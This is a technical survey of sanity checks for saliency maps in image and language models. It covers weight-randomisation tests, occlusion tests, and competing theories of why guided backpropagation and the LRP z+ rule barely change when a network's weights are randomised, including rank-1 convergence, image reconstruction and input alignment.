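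The occlusion results also have weaknesses. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that partly blurred images are implausible inputs and that other ways of altering an image would give different scores. Their comparison had no edge detector, so it is hard to tell whether guided backpropagation did well because it reflects the network's computation or because it highlights outlines, which tend to fall on the object.

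### Signs and tasks

Some of the failures depend on how researchers process the maps. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but with absolute values it stayed well above zero. Binder and colleagues report that Sundararajan and Taly made the same point in 2018, that Integrated Gradients passes when the signs are kept. Most people see only a heat map of absolute values, though, so the failure still applies to the maps they see.

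Multiplying by the input also affects how much of a saliency map survives randomisation. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, removed the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ from Integrated Gradients and kept only the averaged gradient. On an image network, the SSIM after randomisation was then almost half as high, because much of what had survived came from the input image.

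Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. In a picture of a single digit, the digit is the correct thing to highlight, and a random network's saliency map may highlight it too because the picture contains nothing else. They therefore built tasks in which the network had to use one object and ignore another. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs with a random network, but only the espresso with the trained network. The plain gradient did the same.

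The claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights is too strong. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is mainly example maps, without similarity scores, but a theory should explain why the method can pick out the right object in their images while its maps of ordinary photographs look unchanged after the weights are randomised. They also conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

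### Transformers and language models

Many current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to decide how strongly each part of the input affects the others. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the weight test on two older convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with 565 images. These are the rank correlations of absolute scores between the trained and randomised networks, where 0 means that the two maps are unrelated:

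| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| LRP (epsilon rule) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The main pattern held on the transformer. Gradient maps changed completely, while Integrated Gradients maps kept some of their structure. The highest correlation, 0.45, came from another version of LRP. The objection about noise applies here too, so the gradient's zero correlation is weak evidence in its favour. The randomisation was also incomplete, because the normalisation layers and part of the attention mechanism kept their trained values.

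LIME had a different problem because it divides the image into regions before it runs the model, and the outlines of those regions stay in the map. On VGG-16 and the transformer, the edges in its maps therefore matched almost as well after randomisation as before, with a correlation of about 0.86.

The experiment did not include guided backpropagation. Its rule applies to ReLUs, and ViT-B/16 uses a different non-linear function, so the best-known failure does not carry over directly. But other methods have shown a gap between randomisation and occlusion tests on a transformer. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found two methods that scored well when the researchers altered the input, but whose maps hardly changed by one measure when the weights were randomised.

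That measure, cosine similarity, has the opposite fault to SSIM because it can be high for smooth maps that rank regions differently. If three regions score (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) before randomisation and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) after it, the cosine similarity is 0.99, but the rank correlation is −0.5. In *qZACH-ViT*, the model's built-in map after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, but the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped barely more than expected by chance.

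Other recent results are more favourable. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduced a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector but change substantially when the model's weights are randomized, so looking like edges doesn't by itself prove that a method ignores the model. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both report that their own maps for transformers pass the randomization test. Developers benefit from reporting a pass, and a pass is less informative than a failure.

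Evidence on language models is limited. Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested BERT, an early language transformer, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients scores changed after randomisation whether or not they were multiplied by the input. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and when the scores for that list are added up, positive and negative values cancel, so little of the input's pattern remains. The results were averaged over only ten examples.

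A related problem appears in research on how language models work internally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to break models' internal activity into separate features. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted which words would activate it. The scores were similar for trained models and models with random weights.

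## Why do some saliency maps barely change when a network's weights are randomised?

Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP produce maps that barely change in the randomisation test. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) traced this to the way guided backpropagation redraws the input image. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) showed that LRP's z+ rule loses information from the upper layers as it works back towards the input. Binder and colleagues defend the methods and argue that even a faithful map should change only partly.

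### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues begin with a network simple enough to analyse in full. It cuts the image into small overlapping patches $y_1, \dots, y_J$, compares each patch with $N$ filters $w_1, \dots, w_N$, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results to get a logit:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J} V_{ij}\,\text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot y_j).$$

The filters and the weights $V_{ij}$ are all drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The network has learned nothing, so a good explanation of its output should look like noise.

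Each saliency method builds its map by adding up filters at every patch. The methods differ in which filters they include:

| Method | Contribution of filter $i$ at patch $j$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $V_{ij} w_i$ | $w_i \cdot y_j > 0$ |
| DeconvNet | $V_{ij} w_i$ | $V_{ij} > 0$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $V_{ij} w_i$ | both |

The condition $V_{ij} > 0$ comes from what Nie and colleagues call the backward ReLU, the step that blocks negative signals on their way back to the image.

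Because $V_{ij}$ and $w_i$ are independent, the average contribution over many filters is the average of $V_{ij}$ multiplied by the average of $w_i$, counting any value that a condition excludes as zero. For the gradient, the average of $V_{ij}$ is zero because positive and negative weights are equally common. For DeconvNet, the average of $V_{ij}$ is positive, but the average of $w_i$ is zero because the filters point in all directions. Both methods therefore produce noise.

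For guided backpropagation, neither average is zero. The weights average $c/\sqrt{2\pi}$, with the negative ones counted as zero. The filters that remain all point to the same side as the patch, so their sideways parts cancel and their average points along the patch itself:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (\text{contribution of filter } i \text{ at patch } j) \;\approx\; \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert} = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y_j}{\lVert y_j \rVert}.$$

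At every position, the method returns a scaled copy of the patch, and these copies, put back in their places, form the original image. The theorem is that, for large enough $N$, the guided backpropagation map of this random network is approximately $x$, whichever class the user asks about. The proof also assumes that all patches have the same length $\lVert y_j \rVert$ and ignores the image border. If the lengths differ, dim patches appear too bright, but the picture should still be recognisable.

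The averaging works only if there are enough filters. On the order of $p/\varepsilon^2$ filters are enough to bring the error in the average below $\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the number of values in a filter. A 3×3 filter with three colour channels has $p = 27$, so an error of 0.1 takes roughly 27/0.01 = 2,700 filters, which Nie and colleagues give as order $10^3$. In a fully connected network, each first-layer unit takes the whole image as input, so $p$ is 150,528 for a 224×224 colour image, and the formula gives about 15 million units for the same error.

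This predicts that guided backpropagation should redraw the image in a random convolutional network but not in a random fully connected one. In the experiment, a convolutional network with 256 filters of size 7×7 produced a recognisable cat, while a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. On smaller images, even 70,000 hidden units produced a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters. Those 64 filters were enough for a recognisable picture, although the formula gives a far larger number, which is sufficient but not necessary.

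#### Max-pooling and depth

DeconvNet produces clear pictures in practice, although the theorem for the small network predicts noise. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to max-pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps only the largest value in each small window. During the backward pass, the signal goes only through the unit that had the largest value. That value was usually positive, which means $w_i \cdot y_j > 0$. Max-pooling thus restores the condition that DeconvNet leaves out, so DeconvNet behaves much like guided backpropagation.

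The match is imperfect because max-pooling picks one value from a window even when all of them are zero, and drops all but one when several are positive. These errors remain however many filters the network has, and they might explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's pictures. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognisable cat, while the gradient map stayed noisy.

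Depth makes little difference as long as the weights are random. In a deep random network, the backward signal that reaches the first layer is again approximately Gaussian with mean zero, so the same calculation applies. On VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the fine details of the image.

#### Trained weights

The theorems do not cover trained networks, for which the argument is less rigorous. Trained filters in the first layer mostly detect edges. A patch without an edge activates none of them, so it disappears from the map, and later layers remove more patches. Nie and colleagues call the result partial recovery of the image. This explains why guided backpropagation produces maps that resemble an edge detector's but leave out some of the background, whereas an edge detector marks every edge.

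Nie and colleagues next argue that the choice of class hardly affects the map. They plotted histograms of the weights entering two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, and the two histograms were nearly the same. They infer that every unit in this layer sends back nearly the same picture, so it makes little difference how a class combines the units. But similar histograms are weak evidence for this, because two units can have the same weights and apply them to different features. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2), for example, have identical histograms.

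The experiments support the conclusion better than the histograms do. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two random classes on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the maps differed much more for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed despite the new label.

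In another experiment, Nie and colleagues tested which layers affect the guided backpropagation map. They loaded VGG-16's trained weights up to a chosen layer and left the rest random. The more convolutional layers had trained weights, the more background disappeared from the map. Once all the convolutional layers had them, loading trained weights into the fully connected layers as well barely changed the map. When they randomised a single layer, the effect was largest near the input. Randomising the first layer blurred the map, but randomising a late convolutional layer left it clean.

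So Nie and colleagues go too far when they conclude that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. The map depends on the convolutional layers, which are part of what the network learned. This may be why, in the earlier experiment that combined photographs of an espresso and a baboon, the map for a trained network showed only the espresso. If a network's task never requires detecting the baboon, the network can learn filters that don't respond to it. Nie and colleagues did not test such a case.

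Sixt and colleagues found a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues had used for guided backpropagation. The bug kept the maps identical even after the randomisation reached the early layers, so the original results probably exaggerate the failure. With correct code, the map still did not change when Sixt and colleagues randomised VGG-16's last layer. Guided backpropagation maps therefore depend on the weights of the early layers but barely depend on those of the later layers.

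### The z+ rule and products of non-negative matrices

For one layer, the z+ rule amounts to multiplying the relevance by a matrix with the entries

$$Z_{ij} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+},$$

where $z_{ij}^+$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A map for a network with $n$ layers is then a product,

$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r,$$

where $r$ contains the logit of the chosen class and zeros for all other classes. None of the matrices has a negative entry.

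Sixt and colleagues proved a theorem about such products. Let $A_1, A_2, A_3, \dots$ be matrices without negative entries, of bounded size, that approach a limit. Exclude the cases in which the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles to each other. Then the product $A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots$ approaches a matrix of rank 1, which means that it has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$ for two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Multiplying such a matrix by any vector $v$ gives

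$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\, c.$$

The bracket is a single number, so the result is always a multiple of $c$. Users see maps only after rescaling, which removes the number's magnitude and keeps only its sign.

In the excluded cases, two columns are at right angles. Because neither has negative entries, they have no non-zero position in common, so the two corresponding units draw positive contributions from entirely separate inputs. Their relevance can then stay unmixed. If every pair of units shares some input, their relevance mixes a little more at each layer.

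A small example shows how fast this happens. Suppose that every layer has the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

and that relevance starts at (1, 0) when the user asks about "cat" and at (0, 1) for "dog".

| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.300, 0.700) |
| 2 | (0.580, 0.420) | (0.420, 0.580) |
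| 3 | (0.532, 0.468) | (0.468, 0.532) |
| 5 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

Each layer multiplies the difference between the two maps by 0.4. After five layers, their cosine similarity is 0.9998, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Randomising the last layer would still barely change the map, because it only changes the vector that enters the remaining four layers.

Negative entries can prevent the collapse. With a minus sign on the upper right entry,

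$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & -0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix},$$

five layers turn (1, 0) into (−0.112, 0.230) and (0, 1) into (−0.230, −0.112). Both vectors are shorter, but they are still exactly at right angles, so the map keeps all the information about where it started. Negative entries don't always have this effect. If both 0.3s become −0.3, the two maps end up at (0.505, −0.495) and (−0.495, 0.505), which are nearly the same picture with the signs reversed.

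#### How far real networks converge

A theorem about infinite products doesn't establish what happens in a network of 6 or 50 layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured it. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two random vectors, propagated both back towards the input by the method's usual rule, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results at each layer, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images and five random vectors per image.

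Of the methods tested, only DeepLIFT and LRP's basic rule did not converge. The others reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, though one version of LRP converged less strongly on VGG-16. With the z+ rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. LRP's basic rule is a useful comparison because it keeps negative contributions. In ReLU networks, it gives the same result as gradient times input.

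For convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues calculated the similarity separately at each position in the image. A value of 0.99 means the pattern at each position is nearly fixed, but one region could still become brighter than another. How much the positions mix depends on the architecture. Convolutions of size 1×1 never mix neighbouring positions, so relevance converges only within each position. Larger filters overlap and spread relevance between positions, though more slowly than fully connected layers do. In ResNet-50, the last group of layers works on a grid of only 7×7 positions, so a few 3×3 filters are enough to mix most of the image.

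Whole maps from the converging methods also hardly differed between classes. When Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, these methods had an SSIM very close to 1, and the others had values between 0.4 and 0.8. For a picture of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the z+ maps for the two animals were almost identical.

#### A prediction about DeepLIFT

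DeepLIFT, a method by Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences from a reference input, instead of derivatives, back through the network. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets them mix, since positive relevance in one layer comes from both positive relevance passed through positive weights and negative relevance passed through negative weights. According to the theory, this mixing prevents DeepLIFT from converging.

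Sixt and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the mixing of positive and negative relevance. In the altered method, positive relevance passes only through positive weights, and negative relevance only through negative weights. Positive relevance is then computed with a product of matrices that have no negative entries. The matrices for negative relevance have no positive entries, so the product of any two successive ones has no negative entries. The theory therefore predicts that both products will converge, and the altered method did converge, among the fastest of the methods tested. On ResNet-50, numerical errors spoiled the measurement for the layers nearest the input.

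This is stronger evidence than the match with the known failures, because constructing the theorem did not require knowing how the altered DeepLIFT behaves, and the experiment could have contradicted the theorem.

#### Repairs and remaining gaps

Several proposed repairs add only a little negative relevance. One family of LRP rules gives positive contributions a weight of $\alpha$ and negative ones a weight of $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. The rule still converged with the common choice of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier. On ResNet-50, even this version converged considerably.

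Another repair uses the basic rule for the fully connected layers and one of these rules for the convolutional layers. Maps from this mixture did change when Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, but the upper layers could only brighten or darken whole regions, not change which details stood out within them. Users have also tried subtracting the map for all other classes from the map for the chosen class. This shows the difference between classes, but the two original maps are as similar as before.

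The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, which cannot be written as a fixed product of matrices because its backward ReLU depends on the signal it receives. Sixt and colleagues had no proof for PatternAttribution, another method in the study, and relied on measurements from a single set of learned patterns.

The z+ rule already had a theoretical justification when these results appeared. Deep Taylor Decomposition derives the rule by approximating each layer linearly around a chosen "root point", and supporters had cited this derivation as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found that the result depends on how the root points are chosen. If they stay constant under small changes to the input, the method reduces to a form of gradient times input. If they vary with the input, suitable root points can justify any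 map, so the derivation gives no reason to trust the z+ rule's map in particular.

Sixt and Landgraf also proved that a root point must lie in the same linear region as the input, which is the surrounding area where the network's gradient is constant. In a small network, they found many inputs for which the usual procedure broke this rule. However, they report that Arras and colleagues claimed in 2022 that Deep Taylor explanations do not suffer from the collapse, so the matter is not entirely settled.

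### What randomising the top layers leaves in place

Binder and colleagues question the assumption behind the test. The usual test randomises layers from the top down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. Let $\phi$ be the lower part and $g$ the randomised upper part, so that the network computes $g(\phi(x))$. If $\phi$ does not respond to some pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map must score that pixel zero both before and after randomisation.

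To illustrate this, they kept VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12 and randomised everything above it five times, with different weights each time. In the LRP maps, the surface of a lake, skin and grass remained unimportant every time, and the outline of a fish, a hat and a golf flagstick remained visible. Maps of the activity at layer 12 showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the lower layers had largely determined what could appear in the final map.

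#### Skip connections

The outputs of some networks change surprisingly little when one layer's weights are randomised. ResNets, for example, have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the input still reaches later layers even if that layer's weights are random. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34 and found that its 1,000 logits were still strongly correlated with their original values.

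Near a given input, one can approximate a network with skip connections as a sum $A(x) + B(x)$, where only $A$ depends on the randomised weights. If the explanation method is linear, the map is also a sum, and the part from $B$ stays the same. Binder and colleagues separated the two parts for LRP after randomising one of the last layers. The part from the randomised path changed strongly, but the skip connection contributed more, so the total map hardly changed. A map that changed completely would be wrong here, because the network's output did not change completely.

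#### Large activations remain influential

The remaining argument applies to any ReLU network. Suppose that a randomised neuron receives two groups of inputs, and every activation in the large group $L$ is at least $K$ times every activation in the small group $S$. The new weights are Gaussian with mean zero. Whenever the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution is at least as great is at most

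$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right),$$

where $|L|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of activations in the groups. With groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3 per cent. With nine small activations for every large one it is about 9 per cent, and with a hundred it is 25 per cent. Binder and colleagues estimated the probabilities from real activations in three trained networks, using 1,000 images, and found that they were generally low.

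Strong activations in the lower layers therefore tend to dominate the output even when the layers above them are random. Binder and colleagues connect activations to maps using a further property, that the larger of two positive contributions to the same neuron receives at least as much relevance as the smaller. They prove this for Shapley values, gradient times input and a family of LRP rules. Regions with strong activations should therefore stay bright in the map. This would also explain why maps that hardly change under randomisation can still do well on occlusion tests, since the same regions drive the trained network's output.

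The theorem covers a single neuron, and extending it to a whole network relies on the observed maps. The argument also does not easily explain why methods differ. Gradient times input has the property the argument requires, but its maps change much more than those of LRP. Binder and colleagues attribute the extra change to noise in the gradient.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept these criticisms and test how much they matter. They randomised networks from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers could not preserve the old pattern, and averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image to reduce the noise. The gradient methods then looked worse, as Binder and colleagues would expect, while the results for guided backpropagation and the z+ rule barely changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only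 from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Most of the gap therefore remained after they had at least partly addressed both objections, though averaging may not remove all the noise.

### Which explanation holds for which method?

| Theory | Methods covered | Main assumptions | Verdict on the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Guided backpropagation, and DeconvNet with max-pooling | Random Gaussian weights and many small filters | Against: they mostly redraw the image |
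| Sixt and colleagues | The z+ rule and related rules | No negative entries, units that share inputs, enough layers | Against: upper layers only rescale the map |
| Binder and colleagues | Faithful methods in general | Trained lower layers under random upper layers, or skip connections | In favour: only part of the map should change |

The theorem of Sixt and colleagues applies best to the networks people use, because it does not require random weights. Trained networks, like random ones, give matrices without negative entries, and the measurements on trained networks agree with the theorem. The proof by Nie and colleagues requires random weights, and extending it to trained networks depends on experiments. Zheng and colleagues later tried to replace both theories with a single account, in which the maps from all these methods line up with the input image.

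Binder and colleagues are right that a perfect score on the test would often be a bad sign. But they give no figure for how much of a map should survive, so their argument cannot distinguish a faithful map with an SSIM of 0.6 from an unfaithful one with 0.99. It is also a weak answer to two of the experiments. Guided backpropagation reproduces the image even when every weight in VGG-16 is random, so trained lower layers cannot be the explanation. And z+ maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical on an intact network. Some similarity is correct because the two classes share the same lower layers, but the network gives them different logits, and a faithful map would have to show at least some of the reasons.

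Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the fault because pictures in the standard datasets usually contain one main object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right thing, and because it is easy to blame the network when a map looks odd. They accept that the fault may be harmless in some uses. For example, researchers have applied the z+ rule to brain scans to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease. Local features are informative in these scans, and there is little evidence for any competing answer. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the rule can show which details the lower layers respond to, but not why the network chose the cat.

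## Does a single theory of these methods predict anything new?

Zheng and colleagues replace the separate explanations of guided backpropagation and LRP with a single one. They argue that guided backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition all combine the weights of active units, and that this combination points towards the input image. They call the effect input alignment. For a map $R$ and an image $x$, it is the cosine similarity

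$$\cos(R, x) = \frac{R \cdot x}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert}.$$

An alignment of 1 means the map is a rescaled copy of the image, and 0 means the two are unrelated. If alignment is high, the map looks clear because the image is clear. Randomising the weights also changes the map little, because the image stays the same.

### Dropping the negative terms

Let $w_j$ be the weight vector of unit $j$ in the first layer, and let $s_j$ be the signal that reaches this unit from the layers above. The gradient adds up $s_j w_j$ over the active units, and $s_j$ can have either sign. The negative filtering rule drops the negative terms:

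$$R = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \max(0, s_j)\, w_j.$$

Guided backpropagation does this at every ReLU. RectGrad is a stricter variant that passes a signal back only if the signal multiplied by the unit's activation exceeds a threshold. Sixt and colleagues used the recommended setting, which blocks the lowest 98 per cent of these products. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a threshold of zero or more blocks every negative signal.

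The z+ rule drops negative contributions, whereas guided backpropagation drops negative signals. Relevance that starts out positive therefore never turns negative under the z+ rule, and a unit with zero activation receives none. Both methods thus pass back only positive amounts, and only through active units.

LRP's basic rule keeps negative contributions and falls outside the theory, which is consistent with the noisy maps it produces. DeconvNet includes inactive units, whose weights point away from the input, so it also falls outside the theory unless the network has max-pooling.

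A two-dimensional picture shows why filtering turns the map towards the input. If we ignore bias terms, a unit is active when the angle between its weight vector and the input vector is less than 90 degrees. Adding the weight vectors of active units with positive coefficients therefore builds up the part along the input, while much of the sideways parts cancel. A negative coefficient flips a weight vector to point away from the input, and the sum can then point in any direction.

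Suppose three active units have weight vectors of length 1 at 60, 0 and −60 degrees from the input, and the classes "cat" and "dog" send them different signals:

| Class | Signals to the three units | Angle between gradient and input | Angle between filtered map and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, −1, 0.5 | 120° | 30° |
| Dog | 0.5, 1, −1 | 60° | 19° |

The two gradients are 60 degrees apart, but the filtered maps are only 11 degrees apart. Filtering made both maps look more like the input, which also made them look more like each other.

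### What the theorems assume

Some alignment needs no assumption about the weights beyond the absence of biases. The dot product of the filtered map with the input is

$$R \cdot x = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \max(0, s_j)\,(w_j \cdot x),$$

and neither factor is ever negative, so the map is never more than 90 degrees from the input. That is a weak guarantee for an image with 150,000 values, where 89 degrees and 91 degrees would look equally like noise. The theorems are needed to show that the alignment is large.

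One of them assumes isotropic weights, which means that a unit's weight vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The sideways parts of the active weights then cancel on average, as they do for Gaussian weights, and what remains points along $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_j\,\mathbb{1}(w_j \cdot x > 0)\bigr] = \kappa\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}, \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

The typical length of the weight vectors affects only the constant $\kappa$. The positive coefficients of the weights then add up, whereas the gradient's terms have mixed signs and would cancel.

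The other theorem assumes that the weight vectors in a layer are at right angles to each other and have equal length $r$. The benefit of these conditions is easy to calculate. Let $c$ be the list of filtered signals at the active units and $a$ the list of their activations. Then

$$\cos(R, x) = \cos(c, a) \times \frac{\lVert a \rVert}{r\,\lVert x \rVert}.$$

The first factor measures how well the signal from above agrees with the activations, and the second measures how much of the input the active units capture. If a layer has as many units as inputs, half of the units are active, and the signal from above is pure Gaussian noise, the factors are about 0.45 and 0.71. A single layer then produces an alignment of about 0.32, compared with about zero without filtering.

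Further layers can increase this alignment. Zeroing a negative entry of the signal at an active unit raises the signal's dot product with the activations and reduces the signal's norm, so filtering cannot lower an alignment that is already positive. Orthogonal weights then pass that alignment to the layer below, reduced by the part of the input that the active units don't capture.

### Random weights that are not Gaussian

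Zheng and colleagues compared their theory with each of three earlier ones, and report that it predicted the new behaviour accurately. They tested it against the theory of Nie and colleagues, whose proof assumes Gaussian weights, by comparing random weights drawn from Gaussian, ring and uniform distributions. The ring distribution is isotropic but not Gaussian, so the alignment theorem covers it and the older theorem does not.

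This extends the older theory without refuting it. The older theorem covers only Gaussian weights, so no result for weights on a ring could contradict it. Its proof barely depends on the Gaussian shape. It requires the sideways parts of the weights to cancel, which happens with any isotropic distribution, and the filtered signals to have a positive average. Replacing the Gaussian with a ring changes only the constant that multiplies the picture.

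Nie and colleagues' own experiments had already departed from their assumption. They drew the weights from truncated Gaussians, which discard extreme values and are not exactly isotropic, and guided backpropagation still reproduced the image of the cat.

The uniform distribution is slightly harder because it is not isotropic. If each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, the weight vectors in two dimensions fill a square, and the average of the active weights differs from the input's direction by at most about 7 degrees, a cosine similarity of 0.99. With more dimensions, the dot product of the weights with a typical image patch is close to Gaussian. Both theories therefore give reason to expect nearly the same picture here, although neither proves it.

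Weights that strongly favour some directions would be a more demanding test. For Gaussian weights with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average of the active weights points along $\Sigma x$ instead of $x$. If the weights on one pixel have three times the standard deviation of those on another, an input of (1, 1) produces a map in the direction (9, 1), and the map's alignment with the input drops to 0.78. This case is closer to a trained network, whose filters respond to some patterns much more than to others.

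### Removing weights

The test comparing the alignment account with that of Sixt and colleagues removes weights instead of randomising them. Their theorem attributes the insensitivity of z+ maps to a collapse towards rank 1. Under the alignment account, random weights do little harm because there are still many active units to average over, whereas removing weights leaves fewer terms in that average.

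Whether this is a fair test depends on how many weights are removed. Setting weights to zero pushes a matrix towards the cases that the theorem excludes, a column of zeros or two columns with no non-zero position in common. If each column has $n$ entries and a random share $q$ of them is non-zero, the probability that a given pair has no such position in common is

$$(1 - q^2)^n.$$

With 512 entries, half of them non-zero, the probability is about $10^{-64}$. Removing 90 per cent of the non-zero entries lowers $q$ to 0.05 and raises the probability to about 28 per cent. The theorem still applies and implies a collapse after mild removal, but it may imply nothing after drastic removal.

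Sixt and colleagues had simulated something close to the mild case. They multiplied random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, with half the entries zero. The zeros slowed the collapse only a little, and after seven multiplications the columns pointed in the same direction to within the computer's rounding error.

It also matters where the weights are removed. If the lower layers are intact and their product is already close to rank 1, removing weights above them should only rescale the map. Removing all the weights of an upper layer would leave no relevance to pass down, and the resulting blank map is also consistent with the theorem because the scale can be zero. A result on guided backpropagation would not count against the theorem, because Sixt and colleagues never applied the theorem to that method.

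The two theories are also less opposed than the test suggests. The rank-1 theorem establishes that the map settles on some fixed pattern, but it does not describe the pattern. For a layer with many random weights, the z+ rule gives approximately

$$R_i \approx \frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k} \sum_j R_j,$$

because the random weights average out over the units $j$ and only the activation $a_i$ is left. The pattern is therefore the list of activations in the layer below, and at the bottom of the network, with pixel values that are never negative, it is the image. So in a random network, the collapse explains why the class stops mattering, and alignment explains why the result looks like a photograph.

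### Large and small activations

According to Binder and colleagues, maps survive randomisation because strongly active regions still dominate the output. Zheng and colleagues tested this by comparing the 10 per cent of units with the highest activations and the 10 per cent with the lowest. If large activations fully explain why maps survive, the weakest units should contribute little to the map. On the alignment account, every active unit tends to align with the input, including the weak ones.

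But the weights of weakly active units align only slightly with the image patch, by an amount that can be calculated if the weights are Gaussian. Suppose the filters have 27 values each, as with 3×3 filters on a colour image, and each group contains 1,000 active units with equal signals. The sum of the weights then has an alignment with the patch of 0.997 for the top group and about 0.36 for the bottom group. Under alignment theory, too, the large activations therefore contribute most to the picture, so a weaker picture from the bottom group would fit both accounts.

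A recognisable picture from the bottom group would show that alignment does not require large activations. Large activations could still dominate an ordinary map, which includes both groups. The theorem of Binder and colleagues is about the relative influence of the two groups when both are present, so isolating the small activations does not test it.

This point matters in practice because other researchers already rely on the account. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves SSIM out of its randomisation test, citing the argument that activation scales persist when the upper layers are randomised.

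### Predictions by the older theories

Zheng and colleagues prefer their theory partly because it makes new predictions, but earlier theories had also made successful ones. Nie and colleagues made them about fully connected networks, and Sixt and colleagues about the altered version of DeepLIFT.

A method introduced after the rank-1 theory was published gives the theory some support. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, which divides a network into streams whose weight matrices have no negative entries. The theory implies that the resulting maps should barely change when the network is changed near the output. In the randomisation test on VGG16, the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was about 1.00, and the correlation between their edges was about 0.99. Maps taken at a layer close to the output changed more than maps taken near the input, as expected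 if information is lost gradually on the way back to the input.

*Hidden Monotonicity* also attributes the effect to the non-negative matrices but proposes a slightly different mechanism, in which the values in the streams grow so large that changes to the last layers become insignificant. Growth alone would only make the map brighter; making the pattern the same requires a loss of direction. Still, the test is better evidence than a result published with the theory it supports, because other researchers ran it and it concerns a new method. No other group appears to have repeated the three comparisons that favour alignment.

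There is also a rival explanation for why dropping negative terms makes maps cleaner, and it does not involve the input. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026) studies an LRP rule that multiplies positive contributions by $1 + \beta$ and negative ones by $\beta$. If the relevance at the output is 1, the positive scores after $t$ layers sum to at most

$$2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t.$$

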